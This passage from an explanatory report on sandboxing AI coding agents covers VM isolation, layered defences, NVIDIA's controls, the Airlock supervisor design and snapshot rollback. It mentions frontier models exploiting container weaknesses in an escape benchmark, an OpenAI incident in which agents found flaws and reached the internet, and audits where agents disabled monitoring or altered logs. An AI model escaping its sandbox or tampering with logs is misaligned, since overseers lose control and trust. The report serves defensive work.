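libkrun's zero is less reassuring than it looks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of libkrun, so nobody knows how many flaws a serious search would find. Even a fuzzing tool helps only if somebody runs it. Cloud Hypervisor had one for the component that contained its most serious flaw, but the project's automatic checks only compiled it. An outside security auditor found the flaw by hand.

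Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't combine the measures into an overall ranking, because users have different priorities. They also didn't test Firejail or bubblewrap. Daytona is a poor substitute for either because it runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default system-call filter and several other protections. The web shop's Firejail profile blocks at least two of the 14 risky features, mounting file systems and creating user namespaces, so it would probably do better on that measure, though it would still depend on the host's kernel.

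### Host files inside a virtual machine

A separate kernel can't protect files that the host shares with the virtual machine. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Accomplish AI reported in July 2026 that an agent in a local session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could read and change files all over a user's Mac because Cowork shared the whole file system with its virtual machine. The site also wrote that Anthropic closed the report without a fix, although the newest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default.

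For the web shop, the developer should share only `shop` with the virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel then still has to defeat the virtual machine monitor or the file-sharing service to reach her SSH key.

### Agents that try to escape

Rashidi reports that capable frontier models could find and exploit weaknesses deliberately introduced into containers in the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark. Daytona's privileged mode shows that real products can have similar weaknesses. Developers should therefore assume that a capable agent may find configuration mistakes that no person has noticed.

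The benchmark measures whether a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has put there, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out. It doesn't show how often a well-configured sandbox contains such a flaw. A model with a high score might still fail to break out of a container with an updated kernel, a strict filter and no special privileges, but a low score wouldn't prove that container safe, because a better model or a longer attempt might succeed.

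OpenAI's July incident is stronger evidence that models can find new flaws. But it happened in a hacking test without the usual safeguards, so the developer can't use it to estimate how likely her coding agent is to attack the kernel while fixing a test.

Evidence about which kind of sandbox best resists such attacks is also scarce. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never test different isolation designs on the same benchmark. The case for a separate kernel therefore rests mainly on how much an attacker has to defeat and on the record of past vulnerabilities.

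## Combining the sandbox with other defences

One kernel flaw can defeat every rule in the developer's Firejail profile, and even without such a flaw, the agent can leak a secret through an approved service. Layered defence means using several protections against the same harm, so that the harm happens only if all of them fail. Extra layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

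### When the layers are independent

In a hypothetical example, a harmful instruction gets past the model 1 time in 10, past the approval step 1 time in 5 and past the sandbox 1 time in 20. If the three fail independently, the instruction does harm 1 time in 1,000. But if approving a command also switches off the sandbox, as a matching allow rule does in Codex, then the developer's settings still list three layers while the instruction does harm 1 time in 50, which is 20 times as often.

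If the layers aren't independent, the calculation must use each layer's failure rate for instructions that have already got past the earlier layers. This is often higher than the layer's overall failure rate. For example, text that manipulates the model may also manipulate a second model that judges its commands. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, social engineering and gradual manipulation routinely defeat both prompt-based guardrails and models that act as judges. A sandbox complements either defence well because the kernel enforces its restrictions regardless of how the instructions are worded.

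An attacker who knows the sandbox can also send only instructions that get past it. The sandbox then adds no protection, and the chance of success is again 1 in 50. Repeated attempts raise the risk too. At 1 in 1,000 per attempt, an agent that makes 300 independent attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

One layer may also depend on another without anyone having documented it. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble agent defences from loosely connected packages, so bypassing one often invalidates the assumptions behind the others. The web shop's developer might allow uploads to GitHub because her profile hides `.env`. If a colleague later unhides the file so that the tests can read their settings, the GitHub rule becomes unsafe even though nobody has changed it.

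### What each layer stops

The table sets eight layers against the three reasons for confining an agent.

| Layer | Mistake | Injected instruction | Unauthorized pursuit of a task | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Makes it rarer | Makes the model ignore many of them | Makes it rarer | No guarantee for any single command |
| Approval | Stops a command that looks wrong | Stops it if the reviewer recognizes it | Can compare the action with what the user asked for | Effects that the command's text doesn't show; tired or deceived reviewers |
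| Sandbox | Stops changes outside the workspace | Stops access to hidden files | Stops every route the policy refuses | The workspace, permitted connections, and files that other programs use later |
| Egress proxy | Stops connections to the wrong host | Stops theft through unlisted hosts | Stops contact with unlisted systems | Misuse of approved services |
| Narrow credentials | Limit which remote data it can damage | Limit what a thief can do | Keep other accounts and projects out of reach | Everything the credential permits |
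| Separate kernel | Adds little | Protects the host if the attack defeats the guest's kernel | Does the same if the agent attacks the kernel | Shared files and connected services |
| Monitoring | Reveals it | Reveals it if the log records the right details | Reveals repeated attempts | Harm done before anyone reacts |
| Snapshots | Restore the files | Restore the files but not a secret's secrecy | Restore the files but not remote systems | Everything outside the snapshot |

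Model training gives the least certainty. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on eight defences against prompt injection. Attackers who adapted their text to the defences succeeded 50% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a developer can't test every text an attacker might write.

A sandbox and snapshots work well together against mistakes, because the sandbox protects files outside the workspace and snapshots can restore those inside it. Snapshots don't help when a key is stolen, so a developer worried about prompt injection should focus on hiding files from the agent, setting network rules and limiting what its credentials allow. If an agent goes beyond its instructions using only permissions it was given, requiring approval for its actions is the defence most likely to stop it.

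### NVIDIA's list, tested on Firejail

NVIDIA's January 2026 sandboxing guidance divides protections for coding agents into mandatory and recommended controls. In the NVIDIA team's experience, the mandatory controls mitigate the most serious attacks that indirect prompt injection makes possible.

The table compares these controls with two Firejail prefixes. The plain one uses `--noprofile`, as zeptoclaw does when nobody has configured a profile. The other uses the web shop's profile.

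| NVIDIA's control | Plain Firejail prefix | Web shop's profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory:** restrict outgoing connections | No, the network stays open | Yes, only loopback works |
| **Mandatory:** block writes outside the workspace | No, the home directory stays writable | Mostly; writes elsewhere in the home directory vanish, but the profile doesn't cover every other top-level directory |
| **Mandatory:** block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | No | Partly; it hides those in the home directory, but those in `shop` need `read-only` lines |
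| Recommended: block reads outside the workspace | No | Mostly, with the same gap |
| Recommended: sandbox the editor, hooks and tool servers | No | No |
| Recommended: use a separate kernel | No | No |
| Recommended: ask the user about every exception, every time | No, the harness would have to do this | No, the harness would have to do this |
| Recommended: supply only the secrets a task needs | No | Partly; it hides `.env` and the SSH keys, but commands still inherit environment variables |
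| Recommended: clear out the sandbox regularly | Partly; each command gets a new sandbox, but its files stay | Mostly; only `shop` persists |

The plain prefix fails all three mandatory controls, but the web shop's profile could meet them with a few more lines. No prefix, however good its profile, can meet the three recommendations to confine the editor, separate the kernel and ask about exceptions.

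NVIDIA gives examples of why write access matters so much. A shell runs `~/.zshrc` when it starts. A changed web address in `~/.gitconfig` can send data to an attacker, and a fake `node` program in `~/.local/bin` may run in place of the real one. The team rules out letting the agent change its own configuration, even if the user approves the change in the editor. The user has to make such changes by hand, because a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

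Hiding files is only a recommendation, which is more surprising. The reason may be that a command that reads the SSH key can't send it anywhere while the network is closed. But once the developer allows a single host, she faces the leaks through approved services that Singh and Srinivasa found, so she should then treat the read restriction as mandatory too.

NVIDIA's guidance also asks for a new approval each time an agent wants an exception. If the developer lets the agent edit `.zshrc` once for a good reason and the editor remembers her answer, an injected instruction can use the same permission later. NVIDIA acknowledges that asking every time could wear her out, so it recommends limiting how often the agent needs to ask. The organization blocks its most sensitive files outright, and no user can override this. The agent can change ordinary workspace files and meet other routine needs through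 a short allowlist without asking, but it needs the user's approval for anything else.

NVIDIA considers rules that check the text of commands redundant when the operating system enforces the restrictions, but still useful if somebody has misconfigured the sandbox. It also suggests running the editor and everything it starts under a separate user account where possible. For the web shop, this would protect the SSH key even when a harness doesn't launch the sandbox, because the key's ordinary file permissions would block the agent as they do any other user.

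### Moving the decisions out of the agent's reach

Some permissions need a decision while the agent is running, such as whether a particular request may go to GitHub. If the program that decides runs beside the agent, an agent that breaks out of its restrictions may be able to change the decisions too. NVIDIA has moved this program further from the agent in OpenShell, its runtime for agents. In the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor runs inside every sandbox and starts the agent as a restricted child process. By October, NVIDIA described a supervisor that enforces the policy outside the agent's workload.

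In the newer design, a small unprivileged program called the broker starts the agent. The broker restricts the agent's file access with Landlock and uses a seccomp filter to catch every attempt to open a network connection. It passes each attempt to the supervisor, which can run in a separate container. The supervisor checks the policy, opens the real connection and inserts any credential. An outer barrier blocks every other way onto the network. For the web shop, the supervisor could let the agent read issues on GitHub but refuse changes through the same interface.

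OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether the permissions stay within a limit the operator has set. If they don't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed it. This addresses the risk that a policy permits more than its author meant, as long as the prover's model of the permissions is accurate.

An agent and its supervisor in separate containers still share a kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel also controls the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent and OpenShell's supervisor in two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. Its only two connections, one for network traffic and one for files, lead to the supervisor's machine.

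An agent that takes over the kernel of its own virtual machine can disable Landlock there. But the supervisor's machine still checks each file request that reaches it against a second set of rules, and the agent still has only placeholders for the real credentials. The agent has to defeat two systems on different kernels to get past both checks.

Airlock also protects the record of an agent's actions. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits in which agents had switched off monitoring or altered logs to hide what they did. Airlock copies its records to a ledger on another system, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has recorded it, because a connection can't be undone, but file operations go ahead without waiting. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor's machine could erase at most the last few seconds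 of other records, although no entry made after the takeover could be trusted.

Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with the Arm security features that Airlock needs, so they measured its speed on a small development board that imitates them in software. OpenClaw, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, ran 12 tasks six times in each arrangement:

| Measure | OpenShell in one virtual machine | Airlock |
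|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (7% more) |
| Part of that spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (33% more) |
| Speed of large transfers over the network connection | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Average time per task with the ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 seconds |

Waiting for the model took most of the time in both arrangements, so a third more local work barely slows down a task. Programs that save every small change to disk immediately slow down more, since such a write took 2.5 times as long. The researchers didn't check whether the agent had done its tasks correctly.

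The case for Airlock's security is based on an analysis of its design. That analysis assumes that the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine work correctly. The software includes a Linux kernel and new code that has to handle requests from a hostile agent. Airlock's guarantees also don't cover misuse of services that the policy allows, which is how OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July. The web shop's developer can follow the same principle without special hardware by keeping the program that makes the decisions, its settings and its logs where the agent's commands can't write.

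### Undoing damage

Snapshots of the workspace let the developer undo some of the harm that the other layers don't prevent. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a change either completes or is undone. The harness saves a copy of the workspace before running a command and restores the copy if the command fails.

In a small test, Yan's prototype rolled back all 20 induced failures. Copying the 250-megabyte project added 1.8 seconds to an installation that took 4.7 seconds without it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the overhead calculated from these times is about 39%.

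The larger problem is that the prototype uses only the exit status to decide whether a command has failed. If the agent deletes the web shop's source code, the deletion succeeds, so the prototype would discard the snapshot. The developer should keep snapshots until she has reviewed the work.

A harness that records only its own edits can also miss changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that keeps an undo log of the files its tools change. The log omits changes that shell commands such as `npm install` make to project files, so OpenDev also saves the project to a separate Git repository at every step that modifies files. It uses `git add`, which normally skips ignored files, so the snapshot may not include `node_modules`.

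Restoring only the files leaves the model with a prompt describing changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the workspace and the prompt together and adds a summary of the failed attempt. The model decides when to go back and how far. On 82 long engineering tasks, two GPT-5.4 models succeeded more often this way than when they carried on, started again or had a safety model review each action. This is useful after an accidental mistake, but an agent following an injected instruction has no reason to go back, so the user or the harness needs the same control.

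None of these systems can recall a message once it has been sent. Yan writes that an HTTP request can't be "un-sent" by restoring files, and suggests compensating actions, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started by mistake.

Rolling back can cause new harm outside the workspace. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a model may phrase a request slightly differently after a restore, so that the receiving service treats it as new and makes a payment twice. AgentRewind restores the recorded results of the steps before the chosen point instead of running them again, but the agent can still repeat a request it first made after that point. Only 27 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey offer any kind of rollback.

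*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) recommends making effects reversible where possible and checking irreversible ones before they happen. For the web shop, the agent could edit files in `shop` freely while the harness keeps snapshots outside the sandbox. Pushing code, publishing a package or changing the customer database would need approval.

### Strict defaults and sandboxes that people switch off

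These defences only help if people use them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people for the SideKernel project, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were currently using an isolated environment for their agents, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

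The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons. Of these, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Inconvenience therefore seems to be a better explanation for why people stop using sandboxes than for why others never start.

The survey is a poor basis for estimating how many developers use sandboxes. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis expects the true share to be much lower. However, the wording of the questions may have lowered the survey's figure. Seven of the people who said they had never used an isolated environment also said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to 33 of 68,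 or almost half.

Strict defaults are most justified for the 21 people who had never thought about sandboxes, because they are unlikely to look for a setting and will get whatever protection the agent starts with. Mistakes in the settings are also easier to notice when the defaults are strict, because a blocked installation produces an error message, while a permissive setting can leave an SSH key readable without any warning.

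Prasakis is concerned about the opposite risk and relaxes the rule of refusing everything by default. SideKernel automatically gives the agent access to the current directory and makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the user's Mac. Prasakis accepts that a hostile agent could therefore destroy the project or offer a malicious service to the host. SideKernel has a switch that blocks all internet traffic except to Claude's servers, but it can't add an exception for just the npm registry. A user who needs to install packages has to open the whole network, which fails NVIDIA's first mandatory control.

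Seven former users are too few to settle the argument, but some strict rules disrupt work more than others. Hiding the SSH key or protecting `~/.zshrc` rarely gets in the way of fixing a test, so those rules can be strict from the start. Network rules interrupt ordinary work much more often, and a developer who gives up after the first failed `npm install` may switch off the whole sandbox, including the rule that hides her SSH key. A network rule with a ready-made exception for the package registry seems more likely to stay on than a complete block, even though the exception leaves a channel for leaks.
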